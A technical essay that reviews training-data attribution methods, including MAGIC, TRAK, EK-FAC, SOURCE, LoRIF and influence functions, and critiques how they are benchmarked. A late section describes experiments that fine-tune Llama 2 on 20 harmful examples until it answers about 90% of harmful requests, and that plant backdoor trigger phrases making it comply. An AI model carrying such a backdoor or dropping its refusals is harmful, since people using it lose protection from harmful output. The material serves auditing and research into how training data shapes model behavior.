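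A model with a single parameter $\theta$ is enough to show the method. Start at $\theta = 0$ and take two steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5, the first on an example with target 2 and the second on an example with target 4. The loss is half the squared difference between $\theta$ and the target. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the steps are

$$\theta_1 = 0.5\,w_1\,(2-0) = w_1, \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 + 0.5\,w_2\,(4-\theta_1).$$

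With both weights at 1, $\theta$ moves to 1 and then to 2.5.

MAGIC starts with the last step and works backward. In the second step, $\theta_2$ changes with $w_2$ at a rate of $0.5 \times (4-1) = 1.5$, which is the second example's score, and with $\theta_1$ at a rate of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. In the first step, $\theta_1$ changes with $w_1$ at a rate of 1, so the first example's score is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. The scores exactly predict the final value of $\theta$ after either deletion, which is 2.0 without the first example and 1.0 without the second.

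The backward pass uses the model's state at every training step. A real training run has thousands of steps and millions or billions of parameters, so storing every state would take too much memory. MAGIC uses an existing algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and reruns parts of the training to recover the others.

This is only useful if the derivative also describes changes that aren't infinitesimal. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the training examples' weights changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should then roughly double its effect on the output. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, so the output can change erratically as a weight changes, and no sum of fixed scores will predict it well.

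A training recipe can often be made smooth with some work. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in the optimizer's update rule, mainly to keep the derivatives from growing too large. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out whatever the model learned from the data in those steps. MAGIC's accuracy therefore applies to suitably chosen recipes and may not carry over to a model already trained in a standard way.

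MAGIC takes as much computation as three to five training runs for each output of interest. This made it 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK and EK-FAC for a single CIFAR-10 test image. But those methods do most of their computation once and reuse it for every test image, while MAGIC has to be rerun for each one, so computing scores for 50 test images takes the equivalent of 150 to 250 training runs.

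A single retraining run without the suspect data shows the effect on every output, so a few such runs are a better way to test one particular deletion than MAGIC. MAGIC makes more sense for comparing many possible deletions by their effect on a few outputs.

### Results on three models

Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC on an image classifier trained from scratch and two fine-tuned language models. The measured output was always the loss on a test example. The table gives LDS for random deletions of 1% of the training data.

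| Model | Training data | Test examples | MAGIC | TRAK and EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 50 images | 0.96 | 0.25 for the better one |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 4,608 passages from Wikipedia | 50 passages | close to 1 | below 0.4 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | about 270,000 instruction examples | 32 exam questions | 0.97 | no better than chance |

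LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed.

TRAK and EK-FAC probably predict small random deletions badly because they approximate the derivative poorly. The linear approximation cannot be the reason, because MAGIC also assumes that the effects of individual examples add up, and it predicts these deletions almost perfectly.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK and EK-FAC, which are designed to predict the average over many training runs but were tested here against a single run with its own peculiarities. Vary and colleagues trained on random halves of the data and averaged five runs per subset. In their experiments, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models reached an LDS of 0.46 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

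MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 likewise applies only to retraining with the same initial parameters and data order. Retraining with a new seed adds the differences between seeds, which for ResNet-9 are much larger than the effect of a random 1% deletion. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds can predict average behavior, but the compute required grows in proportion to the number of seeds.

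The clearest evidence about scale comes from their scatter plots of predicted against actual loss, which show one randomly chosen test example per model. MAGIC's predictions were close to the actual losses in absolute terms. TRAK and EK-FAC predictions were not of the right order of magnitude, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to the variance of the true losses to fit them on the same plot. They did not fit a calibration slope, so the plots do not show how large the error was. One likely reason for TRAK's error is that its formula leaves out a factor that affects scale much more than ranking.

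Even correctly scaled losses are weak evidence about behavior. The Gemma-2B test used multiple-choice exam questions but measured the loss on them, not the number of correct answers. MAGIC could still get an LDS of 0.97 if deleting 1% of the training data moved every loss by a thousandth and changed no answers. The method can be applied to any differentiable output, including the log-probability of a refusal, but whether it would be as accurate there is an open question.

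### Why accuracy falls as deletions grow

MAGIC's LDS was lower when Ilyas and Engstrom deleted more of the data, up to 20%. The two-step model from before shows why. Substituting the first step into the second gives

$$\theta_2 = w_1 + 2w_2 - 0.5\,w_1 w_2.$$

The last term is an interaction. Because of it, the first example adds 0.5 to $\theta$ when the second is present and 1 when the second is absent. MAGIC computes every score with all other examples present, so it predicts that deleting both examples will leave $\theta$ at $2.5 - 0.5 - 1.5 = 0.5$. But with both deleted, no training happens and $\theta$ stays at 0.

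Training on real data creates such interactions among many examples. Deleting 1% of CIFAR-10 removes 500 images, which form about 125,000 pairs. Deleting 20% removes 10,000 images, which form about 50 million pairs. There are then 20 times as many single effects but 400 times as many pairs, so the interactions that a linear prediction omits matter more.

LDS can understate this problem. If every random 20% deletion raises the loss by 0.1 more than predicted, the ranking of the subsets is still correct, so the LDS is unaffected.

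Ilyas and Engstrom describe MAGIC as "in some sense optimal among linear predictors". That holds for small deletions, but when a random half of the data is deleted, a datamodel fitted to random halves should do better, because its weights reflect what each example contributes when half of the others are missing. In the two-step model, such a fit would give the first example a weight between 0.5 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues also found that datamodels fitted to subsets of different sizes were good at predicting different kinds of deletion. An example therefore has no single correct score, even for a fixed model and output, because the best score depends on how much other data is deleted with it.

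### Deleting the examples that matter most

People who delete training data usually want to remove the examples most responsible for a behavior, and random deletions hardly ever do that. If a fact appears in ten documents, as in the earlier example, a random half of the data lacks all ten about once in a thousand draws, so an LDS test with a few hundred subsets probably wouldn't include this case. With random deletions of 1%, the chance is about one in $10^{20}$. A method could therefore have a nearly perfect LDS and still badly mispredict the effect of the deletion someone cares about.

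Targeted deletions need a separate test, which Ilyas and colleagues ran on 300 CIFAR-10 test images. For each one, they looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes classifiers misclassify it on average. They removed the training images with the largest datamodel weights (the top 10, 20, 40 and so on), retrained, and interpolated to find the number of removals at which the margin crosses zero. They then enlarged the set by 20% to be safe.

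For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to cause a mistake. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best alternative method had to remove more than 600 to cause mistakes on the same share. Retraining confirmed the mistake for over 90% of the test images. A random deletion of the same size would almost never cause one.

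Datamodels also predicted the size of the change in margin. Ilyas and colleagues removed sets of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in five ways, such as by influence score or by similarity to the test image. Predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a dataset of satellite images. The wide range of set sizes probably raised these correlations, as it did for Koh and colleagues. Still, weights estimated from much larger random deletions (half of the data for CIFAR-10, a quarter for the satellite images) also worked for small deliberate ones, although the method doesn't guarantee this.

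*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has the best comparison of methods that do not fit their scores to retrained models. It introduces SOURCE, which approximates the kind of derivative that MAGIC computes exactly. SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments, three in most of the experiments, and treats the average gradients and the curvature as constant within each. It needs only about six saved copies of the model, but with six copies it takes about six times as much compute as ordinary influence functions with EK-FAC.

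Bae and colleagues took 100 test examples that the model classified correctly with all five seeds. For each, they removed the training examples that a method ranked most helpful, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the model got the test example wrong on average. A better method causes more mistakes with the same number of deletions. They ran this test on two image datasets, a language task, and a model trained on one set of rotated digits and then on another.

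Deleting the examples that SOURCE picked caused more mistakes than deleting those picked by TRAK, EK-FAC influence functions or two simpler methods. Its lead was largest for the model trained in two stages, which ordinary influence functions cannot distinguish. SOURCE also led on CIFAR-10, even though it did not have the highest LDS there when all methods averaged their scores over several models. So the method that best ranks random halves of the training data is not always the best at finding which examples to delete.

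The misclassification test is closer to a behavioral effect size than LDS is, because it counts changed answers. But it uses only the top of each ranking, and it does not check whether the scores predicted the mistakes. The count also depends on how close the model already was to a mistake. A small drop in margin changes the predicted class of an example with a margin of 0.1, while a much larger drop may not change the class of one with a margin of 10.

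Bae and colleagues could delete a different set of training examples for each test example. This is easier than changing a language model's behavior across many prompts, because a developer who wants fewer misaligned answers has to choose one set for all of them, and the examples that matter most for one prompt may be irrelevant to another.

### When examples depend on each other

Any method that adds up fixed scores for training examples predicts that an example has the same effect whatever else is in the training set. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this prediction can fail badly, using an example with four groups of training data. The model succeeds only if it trains on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4.

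The model succeeds with all four groups present and still succeeds if any single group is deleted, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. Deleting groups 1 and 2 together makes it fail.

Using the Shapley value, a fairer score, does not help much. It averages a group's contribution over every order in which the groups could join the training set, and it gives each group 1/4. Any two groups then have a total of 1/2, so even exact Shapley values cannot distinguish the four pairs that succeed from the two that fail. LDS is undefined on these pairs because the predictions are all equal and cannot be ranked.

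Heidari and colleagues replace the sum with a sum of products. With $z_j = 1$ if group $j$ is in the training set and 0 otherwise, one version of their datamodel predicts

$$\hat v = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (a_{k1} + b_{k1}z_1)\,(a_{k2} + b_{k2}z_2)\cdots(a_{kd} + b_{kd}z_d).$$

Because the factors multiply, a missing group can eliminate the contribution of others. The formula can express interactions among any number of groups with only $2dK$ parameters for $d$ groups, while a full table of outcomes would have $2^d$ entries.

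Heidari and colleagues tested this on small transformers that learn chains of additions. Each chain needed two particular facts, and three interchangeable groups of data taught each fact. The 24 groups allowed about 17 million possible training sets, and they fitted the datamodels to 1,024 of them. On new subsets, the linear datamodel had an error of 0.67 and the best version of the new datamodel had an error of 0.07, on a scale where always guessing the average gives about 1. The gain was smaller when they removed all the groups that taught one of the facts, which is the kind of deletion people most often want to make. In that case, the new datamodel's typical error was about half that of the linear datamodel.

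Most of this advantage doesn't show up in LDS, because LDS adds up individual scores instead of using the datamodel's own predictions. On a similar task with eight groups, one version's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the actual results. When Heidari and colleagues reduced that version to Shapley values and added them up, as LDS requires, the correlation fell to 0.36.

Heidari and colleagues designed these tasks to have strong interactions, and ordinary fine-tuning data may have weaker ones. In a more realistic experiment, they fine-tuned the openly available language model Qwen2-7B 96 times on different combinations of ten small groups of documents that link sports to music. On new combinations, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance, a single product-based datamodel explained 67%, and an average of several explained 73%. A datamodel with only pairwise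 interactions did no better than the linear one. Additive scores were a reasonable first approximation here, but they missed part of the effect.

The new datamodels need dozens to hundreds of training runs even for so few groups, and someone has to define the groups in advance. With 25,000 separate fine-tuning examples, defining them requires a good guess about which examples work together.

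## Single deletions in GPT-2: effects smaller than training noise

An attribution score most directly describes the effect of deleting one training example. This effect is the hardest to check by retraining because it is often smaller than the training noise, which is the variation between runs on identical data. The noise comes from the random seed, which determines the initial parameters, the order of the examples, and the units that dropout randomly switches off at each training step. Small differences early in training can grow over thousands of steps.

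Suppose, as in the earlier refusal example, that deleting one training example lowers a response's mean log-probability by 0.02. Suppose also that this log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 between seeds. If we train one model with the example and one without, each with its own seed, the difference between their log-probabilities has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 0.2$, or about 0.28, which is fourteen times the effect. The model without the example has the lower log-probability only 53% of the time, so a single retraining is little better than chance at finding even the direction of the effect.

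### How many runs a small effect needs

Averaging over more runs reduces the noise. With $n$ runs in each group and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect $\delta$ at the 5% significance level, $\delta$ has to be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

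$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If the effect is a tenth of the standard deviation, each group needs about 1,570 runs. Testing every example in a set of 25,000 this way would take about 39 million runs, even if all the tests shared one group of full-data runs.

Shared seeds can reduce this number a lot. Each seed is used for a pair of runs, one with the example and one without, and the experimenter averages the differences within pairs. Whatever the seed does to both runs cancels out. If the outputs of paired runs have a correlation of $r$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, and the number of pairs needed is

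$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,(1-r)\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

| Correlation between paired runs | Pairs needed for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations | Pairs needed for 0.01 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,570 | 157,000 |
| 0.5 | 785 | 78,500 |
| 0.9 | 157 | 15,700 |
| 0.99 | 16 | 1,570 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of pairs needed when that number is very small (it gives 16 when about 18 are needed). It also applies to outputs like a log-probability, which one evaluation gives exactly. A refusal rate estimated from a limited set of prompts also has sampling error, which the formula doesn't include.

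Pairing takes no extra compute, but it only helps if the two runs stay similar. If deleting an example moves every later example forward by one place, the batches no longer match and much of the benefit may disappear.

### 2,550 training runs

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem when they measured single deletions in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The LoRIF method stores heavily compressed versions of the gradients that influence functions need. The researchers compared it with LoGRA, an earlier method that compresses the gradients less.

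They took 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text and chose 50 of them at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each lacked a different one of the chosen sequences, for a total of $50 \times (1+50) = 2{,}550$ runs. Runs with the same seed had the same initial parameters and the same batches of eight sequences, except that deleting a sequence shrank its batch to seven and left the others unchanged. Dropout was off. Each run had 384 steps, and the deletion directly changed only three of them, one in each pass through the data.

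Li and colleagues measured the loss on each of 487 other passages, which served as queries. For each query, they averaged each deletion's effect over the 50 seeds and computed the rank correlation between these 50 averages and the attribution scores. The mean correlation across queries was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

The 95% confidence intervals extend only about 0.01 on either side, but they only account for variation from the choice of queries. Both numbers could change by more than that with a different set of 50 deleted sequences. The scores were also averages over 50 models, while someone investigating a model usually has only one. Scores from a single model depend on its seed, and Vary and colleagues show that this lowers the correlation in the same way as noise in the retraining results.

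It is hard to tell how much of the gap between 0.40 and 1 is due to bad scores. Vary and colleagues found a median noise-to-signal ratio of 0.39 for GPT-2 on random halves. By the scaling used earlier for ResNet-9, that ratio would rise to about 100 for single deletions out of 1,024 if the noise stayed the same. Even perfect scores would then correlate at only 0.10 with single runs and 0.58 with averages over 50 seeds, so 0.40 would be a respectable result.

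But two runs that differ in one sequence probably stay much closer together than two runs on different halves of the data. The noise would then be smaller, and errors in the scores would explain more of the poor result. The variation in effects between seeds would help settle this, but Li and colleagues do not report it. They also report only a rank correlation for this test, so it is unclear whether the scores had the right scale.

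### Removing ranked groups

Larger deletions are easier to detect. Li and colleagues also used the full corpus of 232,585 text blocks and removed the blocks with the highest or lowest scores for each of ten queries. They retrained with three shared seeds and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token; lower is better). The table shows the average change in perplexity relative to training on all the data.

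| Blocks removed | Highest scores, LoRIF | Highest scores, LoGRA | Lowest scores, LoRIF | Lowest scores, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

These changes include the effect of shorter training, because three passes over less data take fewer steps. The experiment had no random-removal baseline, which would have shown how large this effect is. Still, removing the highest-scoring quarter shortens training as much as removing the lowest-scoring quarter, and the results differ by 17 points of perplexity. Both methods therefore clearly separate helpful from harmful text.

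The effects are concentrated at the top of the ranking. Removing the top 128 blocks raised perplexity by an average of about 0.007 per block, roughly 30 times the per-block increase from removing the top quarter. Even an effect of that size would be hard to detect by deleting one block at a time.

The difference between the two methods was much smaller than the effect of either. With only ten queries, Li and colleagues could not tell which method was better at picking 128 blocks. LoRIF had a clear advantage at the three larger sizes when they removed the lowest-scoring blocks, but only at 25% when they removed the highest-scoring ones.

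### Noisy measurements or poor scores

Other experiments have also found low agreement between scores and single deletions. Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE against other attribution methods, varying how much data they removed, and all methods had much lower correlations when they removed a single example. Since the methods work in different ways, a problem with the measurements is a more natural explanation than a separate failure of each method.

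Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, studied the noise directly by treating a trained model as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the dataset. This makes the effect of a deletion random too. To test every pair of a training image and a test image, they used two tiny training sets, one of 150 images of three handwritten digits and one of 500 images from CIFAR-10. They trained ten models with and ten without each training image, kept the last five saved copies of each model, and tested whether the average effect on the test image's loss differed from zero.

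For a two-layer network on the digits, the average p-value was 0.025 when only the order of the data varied between runs, and 0.33 when the initial parameters varied instead. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding values were 0.49 and 0.69. Larger models had higher p-values. A vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA averaged 0.79 on the digits, even though only the data order varied. Starting every run from the same parameters, as in fine-tuning, is therefore not enough to make the effects of single examples easy to see.

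The p-values are more useful for comparing conditions than as literal probabilities. With no effect, a valid test would give an average of 0.5, so 0.79 is too high, probably because the test ignores the pairing of runs and therefore overestimates the noise. The test also treats all $50 \times 50$ combinations of saved models as independent, which underestimates the noise.

Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of images with a consistent effect in most of their experiments, and they recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs. But finding these pairs requires the repeated retraining that attribution is supposed to replace.

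Nguyen and colleagues also report that on the digits, when the initial parameters varied between runs, no method's average scores correlated with the average measured effects. Influence functions and two simpler gradient methods agreed better with the effect of one additional training step on the example. The researchers conclude that these methods estimate the effect of a small local change to the model, while retraining changes it globally. But with only ten runs per deletion, noise in the measured effects could also have hidden a real correlation.

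Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that noise is the main problem with leave-one-out tests. They deleted single examples from the training data of a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, and predicted the effects by differentiating through the training run, as MAGIC does. The predictions had almost no correlation with the effects measured in individual retrained models. The correlation rose as they averaged over more seeds, and approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds, even though the runs with and without the example did not share seeds.

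Scores can therefore be accurate even if their correlation with single runs is near zero. The methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested use cruder approximations, though, so they may have failed because of both training noise and inaccurate scores. It is also unclear whether scores for a large language model would be as accurate, because few people can afford to train such a model hundreds of times.

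### Changes in the spread between runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also question whether attribution methods should predict the average. In their approach, distributional attribution, an example's influence is the difference between two distributions of outputs, one over training runs with the example and one over runs without it. This difference can be a change in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

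In a small regression task, deleting one point changed the mean prediction most. Deleting a different point changed the mean only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. An attribution method that measures only changes in the mean would rank the second point too low.

The rankings also differ for groups of examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained on random subsets of the concrete data and of handwritten digits, and ranked the subsets by their effect. The top tenth by change in mean and the top tenth by change in variance shared only 8% of their members for concrete and 11% for digits, about what is expected by chance. Only differentiation through the training run predicted changes in variance well, while influence functions did not.

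The spread between seeds also matters for behavior. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 95% of the time on average, whether or not its training data includes a particular example. That example's attribution score for the average refusal rate would be zero. But if deleting it raises the standard deviation between seeds from 1 to 5 percentage points, a developer who trains only one model is much more likely to get one that refuses too few harmful requests.

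Predicting a distribution also requires scores of the right size, because a shift that is ten times too large puts the distribution in the wrong place. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that scores based on approximate curvature often correlate well with measured effects but are wrong by a large factor. To correct the size without retraining, they multiply a training example's gradient by the exact curvature and then by the approximate inverse, which should give back the original gradient. If the result is five times too long, they divide the scores by five. In practice, they fit one factor to many gradients. EK-FAC's predicted distributions looked reasonable only after this correction, although the correction improved the benchmark scores only slightly.

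It is therefore a low-compute first step toward calibration, but it corrects only the overall scale of the curvature. Leverage, redundancy or unfinished training could still make a calibration slope differ from 1.

### One model or the average over runs

With $\xi$ for the seed, the effect of deleting example $z$ from dataset $D$ in one particular run is

$$\delta(\xi) = f(D\setminus z,\ \xi) - f(D,\ \xi).$$

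The average effect is the mean of $\delta(\xi)$ over all seeds. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, a 2025 paper on improved curvature estimates, calls it the average treatment effect of removing the example. Medical researchers use the same term for what a clinical trial measures.

A deletion's average effect across seeds can differ a lot from its effect on a single model. Suppose a deletion lowers a refusal's log-probability by 0.05 for half of the seeds and raises it by 0.03 for the other half. The average effect is a fall of 0.01, but the log-probability falls five times as much for models from the first half and rises for models from the second.

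An auditor who wants to know why a deployed model gave a harmful answer is asking about that specific model. If the developer kept the seed, the data order and the software, one exact rerun without a training example is enough to show that example's effect on the model, as in MAGIC's setting. The result still depends on what happens to the deleted example's place in its batch, because leaving a gap can produce a different model from moving the later examples forward.

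The effect in one run may also have little to do with what the example contains. Training can be so sensitive that deleting almost any example changes a borderline answer. The auditor can check this by deleting other randomly chosen examples from the same run, one at a time. If half of these deletions turn the harmful answer into a refusal, the suspect example is a poor explanation for the harmful answer.

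An auditor who has to say whether deleting the data will prevent the problem in the next model needs to know the average effect, and preferably the spread, because the developer will probably train that model with a new seed and often with other changes to the data. An exact rerun of the old model would give only one sample from the distribution of effects. The auditor therefore needs many seeds, or a deletion large enough for its effect to stand out from the noise.

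## Fine-tuned Llama 2: parameter change and behavior change

Some groups of training examples have effects far larger than the training noise. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers. The model went from refusing nearly every harmful request to answering about 90% of them. In most of their tests, influence functions failed to find the examples responsible.

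Li and colleagues offered three explanations for the failures: crude approximations of the curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and, most fundamentally, a mismatch between changes in parameters and changes in behavior. They kept all three when they published the paper at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. The failures are striking, but the third explanation does not follow from their data.

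### Finding the responsible examples

Li and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the seven-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. In the harmful-data test, they mixed the 20 harmful examples with between 20 and about 230 ordinary instructions. They used a harmful answer as the query, scored every training example, and checked whether the top-ranked example was harmful.

Three of the methods were gradient-based. The simplest multiplies the query's gradient by the training example's gradient and ignores curvature. LiSSA corrects for curvature through repeated small steps, and DataInf does so with a closed-form formula. The fourth method, representation similarity, compares the model's internal activations on two texts, taken at the last token of the final layer, and does not estimate influence.

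In a second group of tests, the queries belonged to known classes: five emotions, ten ways of transforming a sentence, or ten types of arithmetic problem. Li and colleagues expected the top-ranked example to come from the same class as the query. They also planted backdoors, phrases that make the model comply with harmful requests, and expected the top-ranked example to contain the same phrase as the query. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked examples that were of the expected kind for Llama 2.

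| Test | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, half of the set | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 8% of the set | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, one phrase | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
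| Backdoor, five phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, two of the influence methods were right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, so something systematic must have pushed benign examples to the top of the rankings. Both methods traced one answer about insider trading to an explanation of linear regression. Gradient length may explain these errors. Training on the mixtures ran for up to 50 passes through the data, and if the model had already fit the harmful examples closely, their gradients would have been short and their scores small. Rescaling all gradients to length one, as Sindlinger and colleagues do, would be an easy way to check this.

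On Mistral with 8% harmful data, representation similarity ranked a harmful example first for 96% of queries, but its top 20 contained only 16% of the harmful examples. The top 20 for the influence methods contained 10% to 11%.

### Which examples are influential?

All of these tests assume that the right answer is known in advance. This assumption is well supported for the harmful examples as a group. Llama 2 complied with 90.48% of harmful test requests after fine-tuning on the mixture and with 0.48% after fine-tuning on benign examples only. If the benign set was the same as the benign part of the mixture, this comparison is a counterfactual retraining experiment in which removing the 20 harmful examples lowered compliance by 90 percentage points.

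But the harmful examples may be redundant. If one were removed, the model would probably still learn from the other 19 to comply with most harmful requests, so each leave-one-out effect could be close to zero. A perfectly accurate influence score might then rank a harmful example below a benign one, and this test would count that as a mistake.

The assumption is weaker for emotions. To tell joy from sadness, a model needs examples of both, and a sad sentence can strongly affect the model's answer for a joyful one by making the wrong label more or less likely. Representation similarity has an advantage in any test that treats similar examples as the influential ones, because it measures only similarity.

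Li and colleagues checked some of the rankings by retraining. They pooled the top-ranked examples for all the queries and fine-tuned new models only on these subsets. On emotions and sentence transformations, the subsets chosen by representation similarity gave better models than those chosen by influence. On arithmetic, every method's subset worked about as well as the full training set. These results are good evidence against using these influence scores to select training data, but weaker evidence about the effect of deleting examples, because a method that ranks the same few examples first for every query would select a narrow subset even if those examples had large effects. Sindlinger and colleagues test the assumption more directly by training a second model without the suspected source.

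### The same distance, a different behavior

The main evidence for the third explanation comes from Li and colleagues, who compare four versions of Llama 2: the original and three fine-tuned on benign, harmful or mixed data. For every pair, they report the difference in compliance with harmful requests and the distance between the models' parameters.

| Models compared | Difference in harmful compliance (percentage points) | Distance between parameters |
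|---|---|---|
| Original and benign | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Original and harmful | 90.71 | 0.13 |
| Original and mixed | 90.24 | 0.11 |
| Benign and harmful | 90.47 | 0.18 |
| Benign and mixed | 90.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmful and mixed | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Benign fine-tuning changed the parameters as much as harmful fine-tuning did, but it barely changed behavior. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 420 requests, so the 0.24-point increase would be one more harmful answer. Li and colleagues conclude that parameter changes may not reliably reflect changes in behavior, and that this may be why influence functions fail.

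The conclusion about distance is right, but an influence score on a loss or log-probability does not measure distance. It multiplies the parameter change $\Delta\theta$ by the gradient of the measured output $f$:

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f^\top \Delta\theta = \|\nabla f\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two. Two updates of equal length can have completely different effects on the output if they point in different directions.

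For example, suppose the log-probability of a refusal falls by 20 per unit of movement in one direction and does not change in a second, perpendicular direction. An update of length 0.13 in the first direction lowers the log-probability by 2.6, which makes the refusal about 13 times less likely. An update of the same length in the second direction has no effect. The influence calculation gives different results for the two updates even though their lengths are equal.

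The distances in the table suggest that the real updates did point in different directions. The benign and harmful models are each 0.13 from the original and 0.18 from each other. A triangle with these sides has an angle of about 88 degrees at the original model, so the two updates were almost perpendicular, allowing for measurement error.

The harmful and mixed updates were also nearly perpendicular, at about 83 degrees, even though they made the model about equally compliant. LoRA trained about two million parameters here, and two updates in such a large space can differ almost entirely and still share a small component that removes refusals. Some of the difference may also come from the seed, since LoRA normally starts half of its added matrices at random values. The table has no pair of models trained on the same data with different seeds, so it doesn't show how much the seed contributes.

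A better test of the argument would multiply the gradient of a typical refusal by each of the three updates. If the results were the same for benign and harmful fine-tuning, Li and colleagues would be right that the calculation fails to detect the change in behavior. If it predicted a large fall in refusals only for the harmful and mixed updates, the calculation would work for these models, and something else would have to explain the poor rankings. Their results are still evidence against any method that scores examples only by how far they move the parameters.

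Later work has cited Li and colleagues for more than they measured. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, cite their paper as showing that "mathematically large influence scores can correspond to negligible changes in semantic behavior". Li and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked examples were of the expected kind, retrained on selected subsets, and compared parameter distances between whole fine-tuning runs. They did not show that behavior stays the same when high-scoring examples are deleted. The statement by Kowal and colleagues may well be true, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments like their own, which removed ranked examples from misalignment mixtures and measured the retrained models.

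### How much damping hides

In the first explanation, Li and colleagues argue that the curvature matrix $H$ has very low rank in a large model, meaning that the loss is flat in almost every direction. Influence functions use the inverse of $H$ after damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. If $H$ has very low rank, the damped inverse $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, a multiple of the identity matrix. Multiplying by $I/\lambda$ only rescales all the scores by the same factor, so an influence function becomes a plain gradient product.

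This holds in most directions but not in all. In a direction with curvature $h$, the damped inverse multiplies a gradient by

$$\frac{1}{h+\lambda} \quad\text{rather than}\quad \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

With damping $\lambda = 1$ and curvature $h = 99$, the correct factor is 0.01, while the identity approximation gives 1. Li and colleagues derive their result from a series that converges only if the largest curvature is smaller than the damping. They illustrate the result with random matrices, not with the curvature of a fine-tuned model.

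The flat directions also matter less than their number suggests, because training gradients may have no component in them. With Gauss-Newton curvature and the usual cross-entropy loss, they have none. A direction has zero curvature only if a tiny move along it leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged on every training example, so the move cannot change the loss on any of them either.

*Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) measured how much the curvature of the loss varies across parameter directions. On web text, the largest curvature was about 1,600 for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 1 and 5,600 for Mistral, while the average over all directions was below 0.0001 for both. With a damping of 5, the inverse Hessian for Llama 1 shrinks a gradient in the direction of highest curvature 321 times as much as one in a flat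 direction. Neither model's Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity, though fine-tuning with LoRA on a few hundred examples could give different numbers.

Li and colleagues point out that LiSSA performed almost the same as the plain gradient product, which would make sense if curvature hardly mattered. However, they ran LiSSA for only ten steps, while Klochkov and Liu recommend at least 1,000 for Llama 1 and 2,000 for Mistral at a damping of 5. LiSSA starts from the plain gradient and corrects it a little at each step:

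$$u_t = g + \big(I - \eta(H+\lambda I)\big)\,u_{t-1}, \qquad u_0 = g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ a step size, which has to be small enough for the steepest direction. With Klochkov and Liu's step size for Llama 1, ten steps shrink the steepest direction only about 9 times as much as a flat one, instead of 321 times. Directions of moderate curvature hardly differ from flat ones at all. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as extra damping, and it makes the result resemble the plain gradient product whatever the true curvature is.

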